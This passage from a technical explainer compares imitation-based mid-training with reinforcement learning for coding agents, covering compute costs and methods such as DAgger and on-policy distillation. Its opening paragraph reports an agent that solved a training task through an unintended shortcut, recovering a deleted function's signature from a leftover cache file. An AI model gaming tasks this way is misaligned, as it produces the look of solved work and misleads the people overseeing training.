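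Environments also become less useful as the model improves. During RL, Composer 2.5 learned to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor had to keep finding and creating harder ones. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. Some of the new tasks had unintended solutions. In one, the agent was supposed to rebuild a deleted feature, and it recovered a missing function's signature from a leftover cache file. Cursor needed monitoring tools to catch such cases.

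### The price of a teacher

Comparisons that favour mid-training often leave out the compute used to make the data. *daVinci-Dev* used a Qwen3 model with 22 billion active parameters to write explanations for about 10 million pull requests. If that model processed the equivalent of the whole 68.6-billion-token pull-request corpus once, the input alone took about $3 \times 10^{21}$ operations, or a fifth of the compute used for mid-training.

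The real rollouts took less compute. Their teacher, GLM-4.6, has about 32 billion active parameters, and generating 3.1 billion tokens of attempts, including failed ones, took about $2 \times 10^{20}$ operations. The total is small because rollouts were a small part of the corpus. Generating all 73.1 billion tokens with the same teacher would have taken a third as much compute as training on them once.

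Generating data with a bigger teacher can easily take more compute than training the student on it. In the web-agent study, the teacher had 70 billion parameters and the student 8 billion. Each token the teacher generated took about 140 billion operations, while training the student on it once took 48 billion. Vattikonda and colleagues also counted the compute used for the teacher's failed attempts, which they discarded. In RL, generating a token with the student and training on it took about 64 billion operations.

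None of these figures includes the cost of training the teacher. Someone else has usually paid for that, so imitation is cheap for a developer who is behind, though it doesn't help one who has no stronger model to copy. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to learn from it.

They also found that final training runs accounted for only 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Comparing only final runs therefore leaves out most of what developers spend on either route. RL may need more experiments than mid-training because its results depend heavily on the settings. Vattikonda and colleagues trained with 1,370 configurations to find good ones, and the best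 choices changed with how much SFT came first.

### How much a model learns from each attempt

Another argument for imitation is that it provides more information per token than RL. John Schulman and colleagues make this argument briefly in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). A demonstration contains a target at every token, so the information available grows with its length. In RL, the reward for a whole attempt provides roughly one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, however long the attempt was. For attempts thousands of tokens long, Schulman and colleagues estimate that RL absorbs about 1,000 times less information per token.

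The difference is larger for long agent tasks. Suppose each token of a demonstration provides one bit. In the worked example, a token of RL provides one 50,000th of a bit and costs a third more to process, so mid-training supplies about 67,000 times as much information per operation. Even one bit is the most a pass-or-fail reward can provide, and it does so only when success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate $p$, the average is

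$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 0.47 bits at a 10% success rate and 0.08 bits at 1%.

If RL teaches a model as little as this argument implies, a small number of trainable parameters should be enough to store it. Schulman and colleagues tested this prediction with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original network and trains a small set of added parameters. On mathematics problems, RL with about 3 million added parameters worked as well as RL on all 8 billion parameters of a Llama model. The run had about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so its rewards contained at most 320,000 bits. In supervised training, by contrast, LoRA with fewer added parameters ran out of capacity on large datasets.

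*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) opens by asking why RL works so well, and the result makes this more puzzling. The most likely answer is that the number of bits in a training signal is a poor measure of its usefulness. Much of the signal in a recording is about details such as how the teacher phrases a sentence or names a variable. A recording of the leap-year fix might devote hundreds of tokens to the wording of the agent's explanation, while the reward depends only on whether the date now works.

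A capable model may also need little reward information to improve. DeepSWE-Preview's score rose by 19 points after roughly 100,000 attempts, which gave it at most 13 kilobytes of reward information, about as much as a few pages of text. The model already had most of the knowledge it needed, and the rewards indicated which of its habits worked. The same amount of information would be far too little to teach a model a new programming language.

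The one-bit limit is also looser for agents than for models that answer in a single response. Tool responses contain information about the environment and influence the actions that RL then makes more or less likely. The reward determines the direction of the update, but the update also depends on everything the agent read.

Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* applies the information argument to the largest models. But Epoch AI cautions that there is little data on how RL scales and that RL has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models. Epoch AI also points out that RL can make models capable of tasks that no amount of extra test-time computation would have solved before. A developer can't determine how much of each kind of training to do by counting bits.

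### Comparisons at equal compute

In the word-problem study, Zhang and colleagues gave mid-training and RL the same budget by converting RL into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens:

$$T_{\text{RL}} \approx \frac{5}{3}\, N \cdot r \cdot L$$

$N$ is the number of problems, $r$ the number of attempts at each and $L$ the length of an attempt. Their RL setup uses $10P$ operations per token: $2P$ for generation, $6P$ for the update, and another $2P$ to compare the model with a fixed reference copy of itself. This is 5/3 of the $6P$ used in ordinary training. By this measure, the assumed 1,000-step run takes as much compute as mid-training on 341 billion tokens.

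They compared mid-training alone, RL alone and three mixtures. Both stages concentrated on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the range covered in pre-training. Combining the stages beat RL alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems, which had 15 to 20 operations. The best split depended on the goal:

| Test | Total budget | Best share for RL |
|---|---|---|
| 11–14 operations, pass@1 | All budgets tested | 20% |
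| 15–20 operations, pass@1 | All budgets tested | 80% |
| 15–20 operations, pass@128 | 4.2B tokens | 80% |
| 15–20 operations, pass@128 | 8.4B tokens or more | 100% |

A developer should therefore use most of the compute for mid-training if the model needs to be reliable on tasks like its training data, and for RL if it needs to solve much harder tasks. The paper generally advises combining the two, but the last row is an exception, since RL alone solved the most problems when given enough compute and 128 attempts per problem.

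The budgets are inconsistent. The main text pairs 1 billion tokens of mid-training with 100 steps of RL, but the formula converts 100 steps to 2.1 billion tokens. The appendix uses the correct equivalent. If the mixtures in the main experiment had the smaller budget, the 10.8-point result understates their advantage.

A bigger limitation is that both kinds of training needed unusually little compute in this setup. A program generated the mid-training data, so no teacher was needed. Attempts were at most 2,048 tokens long and used no tools. If attempts were 50,000 tokens long, the same budget would cover about 1/24 as many, which would probably favour mid-training.

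Vattikonda and colleagues made a similar comparison with real agents, using SFT instead of mid-training. They trained a Llama student to imitate a larger Llama teacher on web tasks, and started RL from various points in that training. On MiniWoB++, a set of short browser tasks, SFT alone reached its best score after about $11 \times 10^{18}$ operations. SFT followed by RL reached the same score after about $6 \times 10^{18}$, or 45% less compute. Switching to RL early, but not at the very beginning, worked best.

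The table shows success rates on new versions of the training tasks, with entirely new tasks in brackets. WorkArena is a harder set of office tasks:

| Model | MiniWoB++ | WorkArena |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 29.5% (36.4%) | 8.3% (4.2%) |
| RL alone | 43.5% (43.5%) | 8.0% (11.5%) |
| SFT alone | 55.2% (56.7%) | 28.4% (26.4%) |
| SFT, then RL | 67.2% (63.3%) | 35.4% (28.8%) |
| Teacher | 63.2% (61.9%) | 36.0% (44.0%) |

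RL alone barely worked on WorkArena, where the untrained student seldom earned a reward. Even after training on demonstrations and then RL, 14 of the 33 tasks remained unsolved. On MiniWoB++, the student ended slightly ahead of its teacher, which suggests that a few demonstrations followed by RL can work better than more demonstrations and take fewer resources.

This is the most direct evidence on how to divide compute for agents, and its accounting is fairly careful because it includes the teacher's compute. But the saving doesn't account for the 1,370 configurations or the compute used to run browsers. The MiniWoB++ tasks were also short. The best agents finished them in two to five steps, so RL attempts used far less compute than they would in a large software project.

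Chess makes it practical to test many more budgets because the experiments need little compute. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on records of human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then ran GRPO on chess puzzles. Learning from recorded games is a form of imitation, so the trade-off between pre-training and RL resembles the one for agents. For a model with 20 million parameters, RL's share of compute in the best runs rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. With small budgets, the model was too weak for extra RL to make up for less pre-training, but with larger budgets, extra RL improved it more than extra games did.

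When the models had 16 attempts at each puzzle, the larger ones gained almost nothing from RL, and more pre-training was often a better use of compute. The word-problem result at pass@128 was the opposite, possibly because those problems were deliberately harder than anything in pre-training.

The best share of compute to use for RL may not keep rising as total compute grows. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) presents a simplified mathematical model of the whole training process, in which that share rises and then falls. In the same model, SFT alone beats RL alone when compute is scarce, which matches the web-agent results. The chess experiments may not have used enough compute to reach the decline.

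### How much developers spend on RL

Commercial developers have increased their spending on RL. AI industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in January that the laboratories were "laser focused on scaling compute for RL". Exact figures for RL's share of spending are much harder to find, and the best-known ones are for Cursor's coding models.

According to the agency Digital Applied, Cursor used 20 times as much RL for Composer 1.5 as for its predecessor, and post-training took more compute than the base model's pre-training. For Composer 2.5, Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that 85% of the total compute went into Cursor's own training and the rest into the base model, Kimi K2.5. If so, Cursor used more than five times as much compute as Kimi K2.5's developers.

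The 85% appears to include Cursor's continued pre-training of the model as well as RL, though people sometimes cite it as RL's share alone. It therefore measures the share Cursor spent on adapting an existing model to agent work, but not how Cursor divided that money between training on recorded trajectories and RL. Cursor is also unusual because it started from someone else's model. A laboratory that pays for its own pre-training would spend a smaller share on later stages.

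### Costs that recur with each new model

A developer who trains several models can spread some costs across them, because reusing a corpus requires no teacher or working environments. Singhal and colleagues, for example, used the same mid-training sources for both NVIDIA models.

The saving in compute can still be modest. By the estimates above, preparing *daVinci-Dev*'s data took about $3.2 \times 10^{21}$ operations, and training on it took $1.4 \times 10^{22}$. A second model of the same size could skip the preparation but not the training, so it would use about 19% less compute than the first. Reuse saves much more when a large teacher model generated most of the corpus, or when engineers' time was the main expense.

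A developer can also start many SFT and RL experiments from the same mid-trained model, so if mid-training shortens RL, it saves compute on each RL run. This is probably a stronger economic argument for mid-training than the price of a single run, though it depends on mid-training making later RL more efficient, which is still uncertain.

Repeating a corpus within one training run is less reliable. Song and colleagues trained small models on a fixed 510 million tokens of worked puzzle solutions. Extending a separate mid-training stage past its best length made the model worse after RL. Mixing the data into pre-training instead let them repeat it about four times with good results.

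Later models can also reuse RL environments, as long as the environments still work and the tasks are hard enough. They mostly can't reuse the rollouts for RL, because RL trains each model on its own attempts. But they can imitate the successful rollouts, as they would recordings from any other agent. Yandex, for example, put trajectories from its earlier RL runs into the training data for its base model. Some of the money spent on one model's RL can therefore also count toward the next model's mid-training.

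## Methods that combine recorded and live experience

Developers can choose separately who produces the histories a model learns from and what corrects the model. For example, the model can act in a live environment while a teacher corrects it. Developers can therefore combine aspects of learning from recordings and learning from interaction.

Each method below addresses some of the four problems with recordings: another agent produced them, whoever wrote them may have known the answer, they often omit failures, and their tool responses can't change.

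### DAgger

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, keeps the imitation loss but changes the histories. Ross and colleagues first tested it on a racing game, Super Mario Bros. and handwriting recognition. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, adapted it to software agents:

1. At each turn, a program picks at random whether the student or the teacher acts. The teacher acts most of the time at first and less often as training goes on.
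2. Whoever acts, the teacher writes what it would do next, given the history so far.
3. The environment runs the chosen action and returns a real response.
4. The student then trains on the teacher's actions with the ordinary imitation loss.

If the student deletes a bracket during the leap-year fix and dates.py stops loading, the teacher shows how to repair the file. DAgger therefore addresses the mismatch in histories, the missing failures and the fixed tool responses. It also avoids the worst form of hindsight, because the teacher hasn't seen the finished fix. The teacher may still know the library better than the student, though.

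Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 students on SWE-Gym, a collection of software tasks, with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 coding model as the teacher. These are the scores on the 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks that they could run:

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| SFT on the teacher's successful attempts | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation (described below) | 23.4% | 26.2% |
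| Student starts each attempt, teacher finishes it | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger solved about 20 more tasks than SFT with the smaller student and 30 more with the larger one. Li and colleagues also measured how much the smaller student's probabilities differed from the teacher's on histories the student had produced. With SFT, this difference fell to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126 as training continued. DAgger kept it near 0.10, which suggests that it reduces the mismatch.

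The comparison is much less informative about RL. GRPO used only 293 tasks, while the other methods had 2,338 available, and it started from the untrained model rather than from a model that had gone through SFT. All the scores are low by current standards. DAgger's advantage might also shrink with better SFT data, as the benefit of mid-training did.

### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the student makes the whole attempt and the teacher only scores it. The version in Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, from October 2025, gives each token the student wrote an advantage of

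$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Suppose the student opens calendar.py, a choice it gave a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given 1%. The advantage is about −3.9, so training makes that choice less likely. When both models give a choice the same probability, the advantage is zero. On average, these updates reduce the reverse KL divergence, which measures how much the student's probabilities differ from the teacher's on the student's own text.

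This gives the student feedback on every token, whereas GRPO gives one reward for the whole attempt. The teacher can also score unfinished attempts, and it can process all the tokens of an attempt at once because it doesn't have to generate them.

Thinking Machines cites figures from Alibaba's Qwen team that show a large saving in compute from on-policy distillation. After SFT, the team's model scored 55.0% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Starting from that model, RL raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, whereas on-policy distillation raised it from 55.0% to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours.

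In Thinking Machines' own experiment, distillation raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 60% to 70% with about $1.7 \times 10^{20}$ operations, including the teacher's. The company estimates that SFT would have needed 9 times as much compute with an existing dataset, and about 30 times as much if the teacher had to generate the data. The estimate extrapolates a trend from 400,000 examples to 2 million, and nobody ran SFT at that larger scale.

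These comparisons also leave out the compute used to train the teacher. In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained a base model with RL for 70 steps, then distilled the trained model back into the original base model. The distillation took fewer than 10 steps and 50 to 100 times less compute. The company concludes that RL uses most of its compute to search for good strategies and much less to learn them. Distillation can skip the search only if another model has already done it.

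Laboratories therefore often use distillation after RL. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how the developers of DeepSeek-V4 train a specialist for each domain with SFT and GRPO, then distil all the specialists into one student. NVIDIA used more than ten specialist teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. In these pipelines the teachers are usually the same size as the student.

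Distilling from a weaker teacher can make a model worse. When SIA-Lab, a joint laboratory of Tsinghua AIR and ByteDance Seed, distilled a small model that scored 51.3 on AIME 2024 into a larger one that scored 56.7, the larger model's score fell to about 50. The laboratory reports better results from Direct-OPD, which compares the small model before and after RL and transfers only what changed.

### Distillation over many turns

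Those results come from mathematics, where the model writes a single answer. On software tasks, on-policy distillation beat SFT by only 0.5 points with the smaller student and 2.8 with the larger. It was especially weak early in training. After 3,000 examples, the smaller student solved 13% of a 100-task sample with on-policy distillation and 20% with DAgger. Li and colleagues attribute this to the student's early attempts, which often go wrong quickly, so the teacher ends up scoring attempts that are already failing.

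*On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) finds that the teacher gives the student's text a lower and lower probability as an attempt goes on, and that longer training doesn't fix this. The mismatch now affects the teacher instead of the student, because the teacher scores histories unlike its own.

In an example from Thinking Machines, a student model got a puzzle wrong because it didn't account for ice cubes melting in a frying pan. The teacher model penalised the words that began the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, because that answer followed from everything before it. In a long bug fix, a teacher might likewise fail to penalise a step that follows from the student's mistaken theory of the bug.

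Several 2026 methods try to prevent this:

- The curriculum method has the teacher take some of the turns early in training, much as DAgger does.
- *SAGE-OPD* (2026) applies the teacher's scores selectively, depending on how far they can be trusted.
- *State-OPD* (2026) shows the teacher the state of the interaction without the student's earlier reasoning.

*ATOD* (2026) reports that the gap between the teacher's and student's log-probabilities was larger in early turns than in late ones, which seems to conflict with this diagnosis. Both findings could be true if the student's predictions also become less certain late in an attempt, because the gap would then shrink even while the teacher assigned the text a lower probability.

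Developers can also use a copy of the student as its teacher by giving that copy extra information. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that when the teacher saw a complete successful demonstration at every turn, training made the agent worse than no training. The teacher favoured the demonstration's actions even when the student was in a different situation, so it reintroduced the problem of hindsight. The paper proposes replacing the demonstration with short comments on what went wrong at each turn. According to Hugging Face, Cursor's Composer 2.5 also learns from a copy of itself that has received a hint.

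### Learning from the results of other actions

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the model proposes alternatives to the expert's action at each step of a recording. A program runs these alternatives in the live environment and saves the environment's responses. The method needs neither a reward nor a teacher that answers during training. In the leap-year example, the model might open calendar.py at step 2 and find no date-checking code there.

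Two methods use these responses. Implicit world modelling trains the model to predict what each action leads to, and then to imitate the expert as usual. Self-reflection prompts the model with the actual results to generate an explanation of why the expert's action was better, then trains it on that explanation followed by the expert's action.

These are the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. All are success rates except for SearchQA, which has a score for the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one:

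| Environment | Imitation | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld (experiments) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCL, several turns | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| tau-bench | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

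Both methods beat imitation in every environment with all three models tested. Across those models, predicting responses added 5 to 18 points in WebShop, where pages change in regular ways, but only 1 to 3 in SearchQA. This fits the earlier suggestion that predicting tool responses helps mainly when the context largely determines them.

The live responses seem to be essential. Training the Llama model on explanations written without seeing any results lowered its score from 47.3% to 25.0% in WebShop and from 80.5% to 74.2% in ALFWorld.

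The method also helped later RL. Zhang and colleagues ran the same GRPO procedure from each starting point in three environments, and the models trained with early experience performed better afterward than those trained with imitation alone. Their lead grew during RL in some cases and narrowed in others. This is better evidence that early training can help RL than most mid-training studies offer, although the tasks are much shorter than real software work.

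Early Experience supplies real responses to the model's own choices, including bad ones. But each alternative is a single step away from the expert's history, so the model gets no practice at continuing after two mistakes in a row. The explanations also assume that the expert's action was better, but some alternatives would have worked too. In the paper's experiments, self-reflection worked best with only two to four alternatives per step.

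### Learning to choose between two actions

*Agentic Critical Training* (ACT; Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used similar pairs of actions without running the alternatives. ACT shows the model a history and two actions in random order, one taken next by the expert and one proposed by the model itself. The model writes its own reasoning about them, instead of copying an explanation, and picks one. Training uses GRPO, with a reward of 1 for picking the expert's action and 0.1 for picking another permitted one.

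ACT comes before ordinary imitation, and RL on whole tasks can follow. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over three runs:

| Training | ALFWorld | ALFWorld, new settings | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 85.7 | 79.9 | 28.0 | 21.9 |
| ACT, then imitation | 89.8 | 83.6 | 32.0 | 32.9 |
| Imitation, then RL | 94.3 | 90.8 | 39.5 | 30.5 |
| ACT, then imitation, then RL | 96.2 | 91.5 | 42.8 | 34.6 |

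Adding ACT improved both imitation alone and imitation followed by RL, but RL still added more than ACT did everywhere except in ScienceWorld. The pattern was similar for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, although its WebShop scores after imitation varied too much between runs to show a difference.

The same study reran Early Experience's self-reflection method and got weaker results than the original paper. Self-reflection roughly matched or slightly beat imitation with Qwen3-8B, but it lowered Olmo's ALFWorld score from 62.6% to 42.6%. The researchers may not have found the best settings for a rival method, but the drop is large enough to question how reliably self-reflection transfers to new models.

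ACT teaches a model to reject its own likely mistakes, but every history still comes from the expert, and the model never sees how a tool would respond to the alternatives. ACT also treats any action that differs from the expert's as wrong. That suits household simulations with a short list of permitted actions, but in the leap-year fix, searching for "February" might be just as good as searching for "parse_date", and ACT would teach the model to reject it.

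### Disturbing the recordings

A developer without a live environment can edit the recordings instead. Lv and colleagues, who found that SFT models cope badly when tools change, propose Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning (PAFT) as a remedy. It replaces 30% of the clean trajectories with disturbed ones of three kinds:

- An unexpected tool response, such as a message that a tool is obsolete, followed by a suitable correction.
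- A fatal error with no alternative tool, followed by a refusal to answer.
- Reworded tool names and descriptions.

The table shows the effect on four of their hardest tests after 800 training steps. The first three rows give the change in accuracy from the undisturbed test, in points:

| Test | Ordinary SFT | PAFT |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar tool name now does something else | −50.4 | −4.1 |
| An error names the tool to use instead | −45.3 | −5.3 |
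| Tools must run in the reverse order | −28.0 | −9.8 |
| Refusals after a fatal error | 0.2% | 99.6% |

The model still followed error messages that named another tool, so it hadn't simply learned to refuse whenever something went wrong. Much of the weakness therefore came from clean data rather than from imitation itself.

Training on each kind of disturbance mainly fixed the matching kind of failure. Training on fatal errors alone raised refusals to 99.2%, but performance on the obsolete-tool test still dropped by 36.5 points, so developers have to anticipate what will change. PAFT partly makes up for the missing failures and fixed responses in recorded data, but the failures and responses it adds are synthetic, and the histories still don't come from the student model. All the evidence comes from one small model using simple lookup tools.

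### One loss for recordings and live attempts

Developers can also train on recordings and live attempts at the same time. Song and colleagues do this by writing RL as a form of weighted imitation. Every token in a recorded text has a weight of 1. For live attempts, the failures get a weight of 0, and each success gets

$$w = \frac{1}{\hat{p}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of attempts at that task that succeeded. If 4 of 16 attempts fix the leap-year bug, each of the four gets a weight of 4. If only one does, it gets a weight of 16. Both kinds of data can then go into the same batch with the same loss.

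Researchers trained a 124-million-parameter model on logic puzzles, mixing the mid-training data into both pre-training and RL. The best models trained this way finished with higher accuracy than the best model trained in separate stages, including on puzzles larger than any in training, but training in separate stages gave higher accuracy at intermediate compute budgets.

Accuracy before RL did not predict accuracy after it. On the main puzzles, the staged comparison model scored higher than every mixed model before RL, but the best mixed models scored higher after it. The same thing happened with a 760-million-parameter model. After RL on mathematics, the versions that had kept some mid-training data in the mix were worse at coding than the others, but after all versions had identical RL on coding, the mixed ones scored higher on both coding tests. Kang and colleagues' SFT experiments support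 the same conclusion.

Mixing recorded and live experience lets the model learn from its own attempts before it has finished learning from the teacher's, but it doesn't correct anything in the recordings. None of these models used tools, and an agent version would need live environments for more of training.

### Reusing the rollouts from RL

RL itself produces recordings, which developers usually discard after each update. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) saved every attempt from a 1,000-step RL run on mathematics problems. They then trained a fresh copy of the base model to imitate the attempts in their original order, with one update per batch. They used no rewards and didn't separate correct attempts from incorrect ones. Throughout training, the copy's scores stayed within about a point of the original run's on average.

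This works because the late attempts come from a model that RL has already improved. Imitating all of them, including the failures, moves the copy towards that model's overall behaviour. When the researchers reversed the order, the score on one mathematics test rose from 57% to 70% within 100 updates, then fell back to 57% as the copy trained on earlier and earlier attempts.

Repeating the RL updates on the saved attempts failed badly, with accuracy falling to nearly zero by step 100. For a given problem, those updates push the copy, $\hat{\pi}$, to increase

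$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t^{+} \,\|\, \hat{\pi}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_t \,\|\, \hat{\pi})$$

where $\pi_t$ is the model that made the attempts and $\pi_t^{+}$ is the same model restricted to its successes. The first term pulls the copy towards the successes. The second pushes it away from the model that made the attempts, so a small difference between the two can keep growing. Imitation pulls them together instead.

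Training on the last batch alone, 0.1% of the attempts, brought a 1.7-billion-parameter model within a point of the final RL score on three tests. A smaller model needed the last 50 batches. On two mathematics tests, training a 600-million-parameter model on the 1.7-billion model's attempts worked about as well as distilling the finished model into it. Sheng and colleagues conclude, as Thinking Machines did, that much of the compute in RL goes into finding better behaviour.

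A developer could therefore put the final rollouts from one model's RL into the next model's mid-training, and Yandex already reuses RL trajectories in a similar way. Such rollouts show real tool responses and can include failures. But the new model would again be learning from another agent's histories, and it may gain little from them if it is already stronger. Sheng and colleagues tested only mathematics and puzzles, so it is unclear how many rollouts a long agent task would need.

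### What each method still needs

The table lists what a developer needs in order to train an agent with each method:

| Method | Live environment | Teacher | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Yes | Must write an action at every turn | No |
| On-policy distillation | Yes | Must give a probability for every token | No |
| Early Experience | Yes, at every step of a recording | Recordings only | No |
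| ACT | Only for later RL | Recordings only | For matching the expert |
| PAFT | No | Recordings, and a model to help disturb them | No |
| Recordings and RL under one loss | Yes | Recordings only | Yes |
| Imitating saved rollouts | Only for the original RL run | No | Only for the original RL run |

Most of these methods don't need rewards, so they are useful for tasks such as filling in web forms, where no program can check the result. Far fewer can do without live environments, so as a group they do little to relieve the shortage of runnable software. DAgger can use a commercial model that returns only text as its teacher, but on-policy distillation needs the teacher's token probabilities, which in practice usually means using an open model or one the developer has trained.
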